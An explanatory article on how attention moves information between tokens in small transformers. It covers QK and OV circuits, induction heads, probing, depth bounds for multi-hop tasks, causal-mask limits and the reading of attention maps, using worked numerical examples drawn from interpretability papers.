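# Tracing How Attention Carries Information Across Layers in Small Transformers

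## How a small transformer moves information between tokens

A transformer, the type of neural network used in most current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols) and predicts the next one. It keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence, and each layer of the network updates all the vectors. Most of the arithmetic in a layer changes each vector without using the others. The exception is attention, which copies information from the vector at one position to the vector at another.

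If a model gives its answer at the last token, anything it uses from earlier tokens must have travelled there by attention. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracking data through applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact. It makes one exception, for hybrid designs that replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information along the sequence.

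Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a trained network's weights and internal values to try to work out what it computes. Much of this work involves tracing which token positions the model attends to at each layer, what information it takes from them, and whether its answer depends on that information. The most complete accounts so far are of very small transformers.

### From "a b =" to an answer

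In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer model on one of the simplest prompts that still needs attention. The prompt has the form "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the correct answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The prompt fills three positions in the sequence, and the model's answer appears at the last one, which holds the "=" sign.

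The model begins with an embedding, a learned table that holds a vector of 128 numbers for each token. These vectors do not encode the tokens' order, and attention does not add that information. Shuffling the input vectors only shuffles plain attention's outputs in the same way, a property called equivariance. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual remedy, positional encoding, in which the model adds to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on the position. Nanda and colleagues let their model learn these position vectors.

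Positional encoding lets a model attend to tokens by position alone. In *InfoFlow*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer model to add the first three of ten inputs. The model gives its answer at an extra token, and attention from that token settled at a weight of one third on each of the first three positions and zero on the rest, whatever the inputs were. Some tasks are better handled without positional encoding. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) leaves it out of a two-layer sorting model, on the grounds that a model tied to absolute positions cannot handle lists longer than those in its training.

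The residual stream is the running vector at each position, and it starts as the sum of the token vector and the position vector. Every later component reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced much of the vocabulary the field now uses for this. They stress that the stream does no processing of its own. It is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added, so an analyst can take the vector at any point and split it into named contributions.

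The next step is attention, which the model of Nanda and colleagues performs with four heads. Each head reads the vectors at several positions and adds a weighted mixture of them to another position. Only the mixtures added at "=" affect the answer. The heads also write to the positions of a and b, but the model has no second layer to read those results.

The vector at "=" then passes through the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies it by one matrix to get 512 numbers, replaces the negative numbers with zero, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back to the stream. The MLP does this at each position separately. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final position's vector into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the model's answer is the one with the highest score.

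Nanda and colleagues tested how much the model depends on its attention heads by setting their output to zero. The loss, a measure of error, rose from 0.00000024 to 24.3. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7. A large increase was inevitable because, without the heads, the vector at "=" is identical for all 12,769 pairs of inputs.

### One head, with numbers

Write x_j for the residual stream at position j when a head reads it. The head's output at position i is then

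output at i = Σ_j A(i,j) · W_OV x_j, with j running from 1 to i.

A(i,j) is the attention weight, the share between 0 and 1 that the head gives to source position j when it writes to destination position i. W_OV is a matrix that turns the source vector into the vector the head will write. The weights come from scores:

score(i,j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

A(i,j) = exp(score(i,j)) / Σ_k exp(score(i,k)), with k running from 1 to i.

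The vector W_Q x_i is the query of the destination, W_K x_j is the key of the source, and d is the number of entries in each. Their dot product is large when the two point the same way. The second line is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and add up to one. A layer with several heads adds their outputs.

Both sums stop at i because of the causal mask, which lets a position read only itself and earlier positions. The program sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero. In "a b =", the vector at a therefore cannot contain information about b, but the vector at b can contain information about a. The model thus treats the two inputs differently, even though swapping them leaves their sum unchanged.

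In this invented example, a head works on two-dimensional vectors. W_Q swaps a vector's two entries, W_K leaves vectors unchanged, and W_OV keeps the first entry and triples the second. We omit the division by √d to keep the numbers simple. The vector at "=" is (0, 1), so its query is (1, 0).

| Source | Token vector + position vector | Score | Weight | After W_OV | Added to "=" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
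| a | (1.5, 0) + (0.5, 0) = (2, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | (2, 0) | (1.330, 0) |
| b | (1, 0.5) + (0, 0.5) = (1, 1) | 1 | 0.245 | (1, 3) | (0.245, 0.734) |
| = | (−0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1) | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.270) |

The weights are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, each divided by their total of 11.11. The head adds the sum of the last column, (1.575, 1.004), to the residual stream at "=", which becomes (1.575, 2.004).

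If we change W_OV to zero the first entry and still triple the second, the scores stay the same because they don't depend on W_OV. The head still gives two thirds of its attention to a, but W_OV now turns the vector at a from (2, 0) into (0, 0), so the head copies nothing from a. If we instead change W_Q to leave vectors unchanged, the attention weights become 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422, while the "After W_OV" column stays the same. Elhage and colleagues call the half of the head made of the query and key matrices the QK circuit. It determines where the head reads from. The other half, the OV circuit, is made of the value and output matrices, whose product is W_OV, and determines what the head copies and how it writes it.

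They support the split with a thought experiment. If someone runs an attention-only model once, records all its attention weights, and runs it again with the attention weights frozen at those values, the output scores are a linear function of the input tokens. They note in a footnote that the separation is limited, because the weight on one source also depends on every other source through the total in the softmax. For example, if b's score falls, a's weight rises even though a hasn't changed.

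The softmax is even simpler in the addition model. The final token is always "=", so its query never varies, and the score of a depends only on a. Nanda and colleagues found that "=" gives itself only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of its attention on average, and that removing this share did not affect performance. If we ignore it, the weight on a is 1 / (1 + exp(score of b − score of a)). A table of 113 scores per head therefore describes how that head divides its attention between a and b.

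In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) did with a trained model what the table above does with invented numbers. Their transformer has one layer, one head and two-entry vectors, so every internal state can be plotted as a point on a plane. The task uses the numbers 0 to 10 and a "+" sign, and after each "+" the model must give the most recent even number. In the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + the correct next token is 6. The query of the last "+" scores highest against the key of the 6, because training placed the keys of even numbers close to the "+" queries, and those at later positions closer still. The head's output is nearly a copy of the 6's value vector. Adding it to the vector at "+" moves that point into the region where the read-out predicts 6. Even before attention, the "+" points lay in the half of the plane that holds the even-number predictions,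 so attention only had to supply which even number to predict. Mahajne and Moldwin analysed one trained model from one random seed, and another run might arrange the plane differently.

### Weight, content and effect

People use "information flow" in at least three senses. It can mean that the attention weight from one position to another is large, that content from the source can be recovered at the destination, or that the transferred content affects the answer.

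An invented one-layer model reads "start 7 red =" and has to repeat the digit. Its single head, attending from "=", gives weight 0.88 to the start token, 0.05 to the digit, 0.05 to the colour and 0.02 to "=" itself. The OV circuit turns the start token and "=" into zero vectors, a digit n into (20n, 0), and a colour into (0, 20c), where c is 1 for red, 2 for green and 3 for blue. The head therefore writes 0.05 × (140, 0) + 0.05 × (0, 20) = (7, 1). The read-out uses only the first entry, so the model outputs 7.

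In a plot of the attention weights, the only thick line would come from the start token, which contributes no information. The digit gets a twentieth of the attention but determines the answer. The colour can be read without error from the second entry, but it doesn't affect the answer. Changing red to blue turns (7, 1) into (7, 3), and the answer is still 7.

Deleting the start token from the softmax increases the other weights. The digit's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.417, and the first entry rises from 7 to about 58. The start token's content has no effect, but its weight does, because it keeps the other weights smaller. A claim about a token's effect therefore has to state whether the token's content was changed or the token was removed from the softmax.

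Some trained models have heads that concentrate their attention this way. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a one-layer transformer whose head gives much of its weight to a start symbol while the symbol's value vector shrinks. The head copies earlier material only when certain trigger tokens occur. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a task where the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at one marked position and zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo proved that any one-layer softmax model that does this with a small enough error must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention on the first token at every unmarked position. This is because softmax weights must add up to one. If they went to ordinary tokens, the model could output zero only by erasing those tokens' values, which would leave it nothing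 to average at the marked position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task with no weight on the first token at those positions, using an attention function whose weights need not add up to one.

A heavily read position can also serve the opposite purpose. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to suppress its output for some tokens and another to add one token's content to every position. Both learned to concentrate attention on a single position. That position's value vector shrank towards zero in the suppressing model but stayed as large as the rest in the other, a difference that could not have been detected from the attention weights alone. The researchers also found the problem described above in large pretrained vision models. For suppressing positions, zeroing the value vector changed little, but removing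 the attention to them was disruptive.

One fix is to measure what the head writes instead of how much it attends. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply each attention weight by the length of the copied vector relative to the head's whole output, and by the cosine of the angle between the two. The resulting contributions add up to one, and a source whose vector points against the output has a negative contribution. In the table above, a gets 66.5 percent of the attention but contributes 60 percent of the output, and b gets 24.5 percent but contributes 32 percent. In language models with seven or eight billion parameters, this measure identified important tokens more reliably than raw attention weights did. But it describes only what the head writes. In "start 7 blue =", the colour contributes 9/58 of the head's output, about 16 percent, even though the answer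 does not depend on the colour.

Of the meanings of "information", recoverable content is the closest to the one Yu and colleagues use. Their framework tracks, for every position and layer, the set of input positions whose information is still accessible there. The standard way to test for recoverable content is to train a probe, a simple readout, to recover some quantity from the model's internal vectors. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reports a typical setup for a four-layer arithmetic model, with a separate probe for each layer and each digit of the result. The basic probe is a single linear layer, trained on 80 percent of the examples and tested on the other 20 percent.

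A successful probe shows that the content is present in a form the probe can extract. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the content may be present in another form. In the same study, a circular probe, which is a different form of readout, failed to recover the output digits from one group of models that did the task well. The result also depends on which quantity the probe is meant to recover. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer model to add numbers modulo 59 and probed the vector at "=" for the answer. The probes failed just before the last MLP and succeeded just after it. Yet the vector before that MLP pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the sum of the OV circuit's outputs for the two numbers. Information about both numbers had therefore reached "=", but the MLP still had to convert it into an answer that a linear probe could read.

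A probe can find information that the model does not use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a model merely represents from information that its later computation uses. They recommend removing or changing the information to see whether later steps change as expected. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites amnesic probing, a 2021 method that erases what the probe found and measures the model's behaviour afterwards. A probe's performance turned out to be a poor guide to how much the task depended on the information. Researchers can also replace an internal value with the one from a run on a different input, which is called patching. In the invented example, either test on the second entry would show that the model does not use the colour.

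### What counts as small

Small models in this literature mostly have one to four layers, and the deepest have about a dozen. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examines ten-layer models that extract a digit of a number written in another base, and *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) includes a twelve-layer model for arithmetic on digits. The definition also includes how the models are trained, which is from scratch on a task whose rule the researchers chose. A pretrained language model, by contrast, has learned from text that follows no single rule, and GPT-3, a large model from 2020, had 96 layers.

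A researcher who knows the task's rule knows what information the model has to combine. If the answer is a + b modulo 113 and the model is correct on every input, information about both a and b must reach the final position, so an explanation that leaves one of them out is wrong. The researcher can also test every possible input, while a study of a large model has to rely on a sample.

The other advantage of a small transformer is that one can list its routes. A route is a chain of attention reads from a named source position to a named destination. In the three-token prompt "a b =", a one-layer model has one route from a to "=". A two-layer model has three: "=" can read a directly in the first layer, "=" can read a directly in the second, or b can read a in the first layer and "=" can read b in the second. Elhage and colleagues call it composition when a later head uses what an earlier one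 wrote. A twelve-layer model has 78 routes for the same prompt, even without counting heads separately, and longer prompts allow far more.

Small models are also quick to retrain. Mahajne and Moldwin trained theirs in 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop, without a graphics processor, so comparing many random seeds is practical. Still, they analyzed only one training run in detail, as did Exoo and colleagues, who expect their findings to hold across initializations. Nanda and colleagues repeated their analysis on four more seeds and found the same general method each time, with different details.

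## What the weights and the depth of the model allow

An analyst can learn much about the routes information can take through a transformer from its weights and number of layers, without running it. Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra for one- and two-layer models that have attention but no MLPs. When the attention patterns are held fixed, such a model is linear, so an analyst can expand the product of its layers into a sum in which each term corresponds to one path from an input token to the output.

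### One layer

Write x_j for the starting vector at position j, W_U for the unembedding matrix and i for the final position. After one attention layer, the residual stream at i holds x_i plus whatever each head h has written there. The unembedding then gives

scores at i = W_U x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i,j) · W_U W_OV,h x_j

The first term involves no attention and depends only on the final token, so it can capture at most which tokens tend to follow that one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every other term carries one source token through one head. Applying W_U W_OV,h to the embedding of every token gives a table of how much each source token would raise or lower the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues looked at the largest entries and at summary statistics.

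One of those statistics uses the table's eigenvalues to detect copying. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to those tokens raises their own scores on balance. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were mainly copying. The measure is imperfect because a table whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the scores of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy.

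They made a broader claim based on the expansion, that a one-layer attention-only model amounts to a collection of bigrams and "skip-trigrams" whose tables can be read directly from the weights. A bigram links the current token to the next one. A skip-trigram adds one earlier token, at any distance. For example, after "keep … in", the next token is likely to be "mind". The QK circuit determines how strongly "in" attends to "keep", and the OV circuit determines how much attending to "keep" raises the logit for "mind".

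This split predicts particular mistakes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", its QK circuit must link "keep" with "in" and "at", and its OV circuit must link "keep" with "mind" and "bay". The same head then also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights.

However, the skip-trigram claim is false as an exact equivalence. The exception comes from the softmax total, which they mentioned in a footnote, and a small invented task shows it. In this task, each prompt consists of a letter, a digit and "=". The letters K, L and M stand for 0, 1 and 2, the digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the answer is the sum modulo 3, so "L 2 =" gives 0.

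In a collection of skip-trigrams, the letter adds a fixed amount to the score of each answer, and the digit adds another amount that doesn't depend on the letter. Across the nine prompts, each letter occurs with each correct answer exactly once, and so does each digit. The total score of the correct answers therefore includes every entry in the letter and digit tables once. The same is true of the total for the answers that are one too high, and "=" contributes the same amount to both totals. The two totals are equal, so the correct answer cannot have the higher score on all nine prompts.

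A one-layer model with three heads can solve the task. One head handles the letter L. It gives very high attention scores to K and M, a middling score to any digit, and very low scores to L and "=". If the letter is K or M, the head attends almost entirely to that letter, and the OV circuit maps its vector to zero. If the letter is L, the head attends to the digit, and the OV circuit raises the logit of the digit plus one. The heads for K and M work the same way but add 0 and 2, respectively. On every prompt, only the head for that prompt's letter writes an output, and it writes the correct answer.

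The letter affects what the digit contributes because their attention weights must add up to one. An analyst who read only the L head's table would find that the digit 2 raises the answer 0, but would miss that this requires the letter to be L. To find that condition, the analyst has to compare the digit's attention score with the scores of the tokens that can appear beside it. Those tokens depend on the prompts and can't be read from the weights.

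### Two layers and relay positions

With a second layer, whose heads are labelled g, the sum has four parts:

scores at i =
W_U x_i
\+ Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i,j) · W_U W_OV,h x_j
\+ Σ_g Σ_j A_g(i,j) · W_U W_OV,g x_j
\+ Σ_g Σ_h Σ_k Σ_j A_g(i,k) A_h(k,j) · W_U W_OV,g W_OV,h x_j

The two middle lines are direct routes, in which the final position reads position j once, in either the first or the second layer. In the last line, position k reads j in the first layer, and the final position reads k in the second. If k is a third position, it acts as a relay. For example, in "a b =", information about a can reach "=" through b. If k is the same as i or j, one of the two reads is a position reading itself, so the token's information still travels directly, but through two heads.

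Elhage and colleagues call each pair of heads in the last line a virtual attention head, because the pair has its own attention weights (the products A_g A_h, summed over k) and its own OV matrix (the product of the two heads' OV matrices). A model with two layers of 12 heads has 24 ordinary heads and 144 virtual ones.

The last line is an example of value composition, in which a later head copies content that an earlier head wrote at the source position. But the expansion takes the second layer's attention weights as given, and these also depend on the first layer. Let u_j be everything the first layer wrote at position j, and let W_QK be W_Q transposed times W_K. Leaving out the division by √d, a second-layer score is

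score(i,j) = (x_i + u_i)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + u_j)

Multiplying this out also gives four terms, one of which compares the original vectors x_i and x_j. The term with x_i and u_j is key composition, in which what an earlier head wrote at the source changes whether the later head reads from there. The term with u_i and x_j is query composition, in which what an earlier head wrote at the destination changes where the later head reads from. The term with u_i and u_j combines the two. None of these compositions reduces to a virtual head, because they change the attention weights.

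Two heads can compose only if the later one reads the directions in which the earlier one writes. If the earlier head writes only to the first entry of the residual stream and the later head's keys use only the second, multiplying their matrices gives zero. Elhage and colleagues score composition by multiplying the earlier head's OV matrix by the later head's QK matrix (or its OV matrix, for value composition) and dividing the size of the product by the sizes of the two factors. They then subtract the score that random matrices of the same shape would get.

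In the two-layer model they analysed, most heads did not compose noticeably with any other. The only significant composition was through the keys, between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. They later added a correction because a software bug had introduced an error into their diagram of the composition scores. When they separately ran the model with the virtual heads removed, they also found that value composition contributed little.

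### The induction head

The heads joined by key composition were induction heads. When a sequence contains "A B" and later another A, an induction head predicts B. It relies on a first-layer head that reads from the previous position.

In the sequence "start A B C A", the first-layer head copies each token's identity one place to the right, so position 3, which holds B, also receives the information that A came before it. In the second layer, the query at the final position comes from its token, A, and the keys come from what the first-layer head wrote. In this invented example, a match between the query and a key scores 5 and anything else scores 0.

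| Position | Token | Previous token, written by layer 1 | Score against query A | Attention weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | start | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The OV circuit copies the token at position 3, which raises the score of B as the next token. The start token prevents a false match at position 1. That position can attend only to itself, so if it held the first A, the previous-token head would write "A" there and the final position would attend to it as well.

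The two earlier tokens affect the answer in different ways. The second layer carries information from B directly to the final position. Information from the first A goes only as far as position 3, where it affects how much attention B gets. An analyst who traced only the copied content would find B but miss why the model attends to it.

Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the weights. If it is correct, an induction head's OV circuit should copy tokens, and the part of its QK circuit that uses the previous-token information should match each token with itself. Both matrices should then have mostly positive eigenvalues. On a plot of how positive each matrix's eigenvalues were, all the induction heads lay in the corner where both were most positive. This result tested the explanation because a strong connection between two heads doesn't have to be positive.

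### Sets of reachable inputs

Multiplying out the paths soon becomes unmanageable in deeper models. InfoFlow, the framework of Yu and colleagues, tracks only the set of inputs still recoverable at each position. At the start, each position's set contains only itself. Each layer then enlarges the sets by one of three rules:

- **Max-position retrieval:** each head adds the set at the one position with the highest attention score, and the reading position keeps its own set.
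- **Global aggregation:** the reading position receives all the inputs at once.
- **Specific-position aggregation:** a head merges the sets at fixed positions, whatever tokens they hold. This needs positional encoding, and the one-layer model that added the first three of ten inputs works this way.

Larger sets need more parameters, because the feed-forward parts of the network have to pack several inputs into one vector and later unpack them. For a permitted error ε, the framework gives a requirement of about ε^(1 − md/E) parameters, where m is the number of inputs in the set, d is how many numbers describe each input and E is the length of the vector. With d = 3 and E = 6, the number of parameters does not depend on ε for two inputs, but it grows to about ε⁻⁴ for ten and ε⁻⁹ for twenty. At an error of 0.1, that is about 10,000 parameters for ten inputs and a billion for twenty. These figures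 leave out constant factors.

Softmax gives every position some weight, which may make the first rule seem too strict. Yu and colleagues support the rule with a proof that retrieving any token other than the highest-scoring one can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with sequence length. They also fitted readouts to two-layer models. Training cut the error in recovering the highest-scoring token to as little as 8 percent of its initial value, but for most heads it barely changed the error for the second-highest. They do not present the three rules as a complete list of what attention can do.

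The worked example has four inputs and a fifth position for a classification token, which the model uses to produce its answer. The task is to find the lowest dot product between any two inputs. The model has two layers with one head each, and both layers use max-position retrieval. In the first layer, each input position attends to the input with which it has the lowest dot product.

| Position | Input | Position it reads | Set after layer 1 | Lowest dot product in the set |
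| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, −1) | 3 | {1, 3} | −1 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.7) | 4 | {2, 4} | −0.77 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | {1, 3} | −1 |
| 4 | (−0.2, −0.9) | 3 | {3, 4} | −0.9 |

The classification token starts with an empty set. In the second layer it reads position 1 and gets the set {1, 3}, the two inputs that determine the answer. Input 1 reaches it directly, and input 3 is relayed through position 1. If the token had read position 3 instead, it would have gotten the same set, but input 3 would have come directly and input 1 by relay. The set alone therefore doesn't show which route each input took.

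The example would still work with a causal mask, which this model lacks. Position 1 could then attend only to itself, but position 3 could still attend to position 1 and collect the winning pair. In any pair of inputs, the later one can attend to the earlier one.

A one-layer model can't compare the inputs in two stages like this. For a rescaled version of the same task, Yu and colleagues proved that a one-layer model with H heads of dimension n needs at least about ε⁻ᵏ parameters, where

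k = (T − H − 1) / (H(n + 1) + 1) − 1

and T is the number of inputs. Two layers, with one head each and a head dimension of 6, need at most about 1/ε. For a single head of the same dimension and 100 inputs, k is 11.25. For 200 inputs it is 23.75. At a fixed error, the cost of a single layer therefore grows exponentially with the length of the input, while the bound for two layers does not depend on length.

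The proof uses two input sequences that a single layer of attention turns into almost identical vectors, even though their correct answers differ by 4ε. To produce different answers from these vectors, the rest of the network needs a huge number of weights, because the theorem limits the size of each one. The theorem concerns the worst possible input, so a one-layer model could do better on typical ones.

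Yu and colleagues also used the framework to predict how many heads a model needs. One task adds up D separate maxima, each taken over all pairs of inputs, and they predicted that each layer would need D heads. Errors are scaled so that always guessing the best constant gives 1. For D = 2, the error was 0.00006 with two heads in each layer, 0.059 with only one in the first layer, and 0.037 with only one in the second. The difference shrank as D grew. For D = 6, the error was 0.0020 for the full model, and 0.0063 and 0.0077 for the models missing a head.

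The framework predicts that no model of fixed size can keep solving tasks that compare three inputs at once as the sequence gets longer. In a test of two-layer models in three sizes, the error rose from about 0.001 with three inputs to 0.985 with 64, and the larger models did no better on long sequences. This fits the prediction, but it is weaker evidence than the depth theorem because training can fail even when good weights exist, and the prediction relies on the framework's simplified accounting.

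### Long chains in few layers

A model does not need a separate layer for every step of a chain. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) extended the induction task to k hops. In the sequence "b a e b c a b e b d e a", the final token is a. The previous a is in position 6 and b follows it, so the one-hop answer is b. The second hop starts from that b, in position 7. The previous b is in position 4 and c follows it, so the two-hop answer is c.

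Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for this task, although it seems to need k steps in sequence. This holds even with one head per layer, a causal mask and vectors whose length does not grow with the input. The first two layers find the one-hop target for every position at once, as in an ordinary induction head. The final position then has a pointer to position 7, which has a pointer to position 5. In the third layer, the final position copies position 7's pointer and so points to position 5, the two-hop target. In a longer chain, the fourth layer copies the two-hop target's pointer to the four-hop target, and every further layer doubles the distance, so sixteen hops take six layers.

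The matching lower bound, that depth must grow in proportion to log k unless the model is very wide, depends on an unproved conjecture about parallel computers. The conjecture is that a network of machines with limited memory needs a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the cycle's length to tell one large cycle from two half-sized ones. The evidence is firmer for a single hop. As Yu and colleagues recount, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved separately that one layer cannot solve the ordinary induction task unless it is exponentially larger, while two layers of modest size can.

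They also trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens drawn from a four-letter alphabet. Models with four layers handled up to four hops, those with five handled up to eight, and those with six handled all sixteen hops in the test. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer. The shallower models did better on long chains than the theory suggests, possibly because their vectors had 128 entries, more than the 100 tokens in the sequence.

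The researchers then looked inside a six-layer model with four heads per layer as it processed a single 16-hop input. One first-layer head attended to the previous token. In layers two to six, the attention of some heads closely followed one, one, two, three and eight hops, respectively. The doubling scheme described above would give the same sequence, except with four hops instead of three in layer five. Averages over more inputs also showed later heads reaching further along the chain. The researchers call the single-input result suggestive but not conclusive. The result does show that training can arrive at something close to the construction in the proof.

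### When the causal mask is the obstacle

Some tasks are impossible for a model however many layers it has. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a model is given a scrambled list and a description of how it was scrambled, and must write the list in its original order into consecutive positions of the residual stream.

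In the smallest case, two items, Y1 and Y2, have been swapped. Positions 1 and 2 hold the description, position 3 holds Y2 and position 4 holds Y1. For the restored list to fit, Y1 has to be in position 3 or earlier, with Y2 after it. But Y1 enters the model at position 4, and the mask prevents earlier positions from reading it. More layers don't help, because every layer has the same mask. The same argument applies to every reordering that changes anything, because some item has to move to an earlier position.

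Alur and colleagues proved that two layers are enough without the mask. They also trained two-layer models on lists of ten items, each made of ten random zeros and ones. With the mask, the squared error stayed at about 2.5, the level of random guessing. The same model trained without the mask reached an error of about 0.00015.

Adding blank tokens after the list also solves the problem without removing the mask. The construction works much like an induction head. In the first layer, each scrambled item reads the part of the description that gives its original place. In the second layer, the first blank position finds the item labelled "first" and copies it, the second finds the item labelled "second", and so on. The blanks carry no information of their own, but they come late enough in the sequence to read everything before them. Alur and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist but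 did not train a model with blank tokens. They suggest that "thinking" tokens may help large language models partly in this way, even when the tokens mean nothing. In a related result, Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer model must generate at least k tokens of its own to follow k hops, unless the model is very large.

The impossibility proof uses a simplified model without MLPs, but the result would still hold with them, since MLPs never move information between positions. The proof applies only when the restored list has to fit into the positions of the input. A model that gives one answer at its final position, as in "a b =", can still read every input from there.

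### Several routes to the same answer

These results establish which routes a model could use and which would require a lot of resources, but a trained model may use any of several routes that work. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied cases where more than one solution was available.

In one experiment, a two-layer attention-only model had to predict the second token of a pair. Common tokens had a usual partner, so the model could either memorise the pair or use an induction head to copy the partner from earlier in the sequence. When the context contained the usual pair, both methods gave the same answer. The model memorised the pairs first, which removed most of the errors the induction head could learn from and so slowed its growth. Musat and colleagues calculated that the training signal for the induction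 head falls to a fraction f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v of its former strength, where f_r is the share of rare tokens, which have no usual partner, and f_v is how often a common token appears with a different partner. If both are 10 percent, 19 percent of the signal remains.

Musat and colleagues also trained a three-layer model with one head per layer on the same kind of task. Any two of its heads can form an induction head, with the earlier one writing the previous token and the later one matching it, so there are three possible circuits. The random starting weights determined which circuit the model learned, but comparing the circuits' initial strengths did not predict the winner. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to win only when its own matching step and that of the circuit in layers 2 and 3 both started strong. Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuit in layers 2 and 3 held back the one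 in layers 1 and 3.

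## What attention maps show in trained small models

Researchers plot a trained model's attention weights on a prompt to see which positions it attends to. These maps require almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute the weights anyway. Every transfer of information between positions appears in some head's map, but the maps don't show what a head copies or whether the answer depends on it. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) points out that many other sets of attention weights could have led to the same answer. A map is therefore better for suggesting an explanation than for proving one.

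### Three ways to draw the same reads

An attention map is usually drawn as a heat map, a grid with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it can read from. Darker cells have larger weights in some colour schemes, and brighter cells do in others. Here is the grid for the induction head described earlier, on the prompt "start A B C A", with numbers instead of colours.

| Reading position | start | A | B | C | A |
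| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (start) | 1 | | | | |
| 2 (A) | 0.50 | 0.50 | | | |
| 3 (B) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | | |
| 4 (C) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| 5 (A) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The causal mask leaves the upper right of the grid empty. Only the last row contains a match, so the middle rows spread their attention evenly. The largest number, the 1 in the top row, is uninformative because position 1 can attend only to itself.

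Common patterns become easy to recognise with practice. A head that attends to the previous token produces a diagonal line, and a position that all the others attend to produces a vertical stripe. But each grid shows only one head on one prompt, and the column labels can be misleading because, by the second layer, the vector in the column labelled B also contains information about the A before it.

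A line diagram shows the prompt twice, in parallel rows or columns, and draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), thicker lines mean larger weights and each head has its own colour, so several heads fit in one drawing. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes the software, BertViz, which can also show many layers and heads side by side. Line diagrams make a few large weights easy to see but hide many small ones. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, each line has only 2 percent of the weight and the drawing looks almost empty.

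The third option is a graph with a node for every position at every layer, showing only the reads that pass some threshold or test. Unlike the other two, it shows how reads in different layers connect. In the induction example, position 3 reads position 2 in the first layer, and position 5 reads position 3 in the second. The graph seems to show the first A's identity reaching the final position, but it gets only as far as position 3. The graph also depends on the threshold. The row for C in the grid above contributes no reads at 0.3 and four at 0.2.

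### Position or content

If a head's attention map shows the final position attending to position 2, which holds the word "red", the head may attend to position 2 whatever word is there, or it may attend to colour words. We can't tell which from one map.

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines positional and symbolic attention by shuffling the vectors that a head can read while keeping the reading position fixed. The head acts positionally on that input if its attention scores stay where they were, and symbolically if each score moves with its vector.

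Swapping two blocks of the input measures how positional or symbolic a head is. Suppose a head gives the first block a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.1. After the swap, a positional head still gives (0.8, 0.1), and a symbolic head gives (0.1, 0.8). The positional score is the cosine similarity between the new pair and the old one, and the symbolic score is the cosine similarity between the new pair and the old one reversed. The positional head therefore has a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of about 0.25, and the symbolic head has the reverse. The final scores are averages over many swaps, and swaps between blocks that received very different attention count more.

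A head that attends evenly to all sources scores 1 on both the positional and symbolic tests, and Urrutia and colleagues proved that no other head can. The variance of a head's attention scores across sources is at most the mean squared change in the positional test plus the mean squared change in the symbolic test, so if both changes are zero, all the attention scores are equal.

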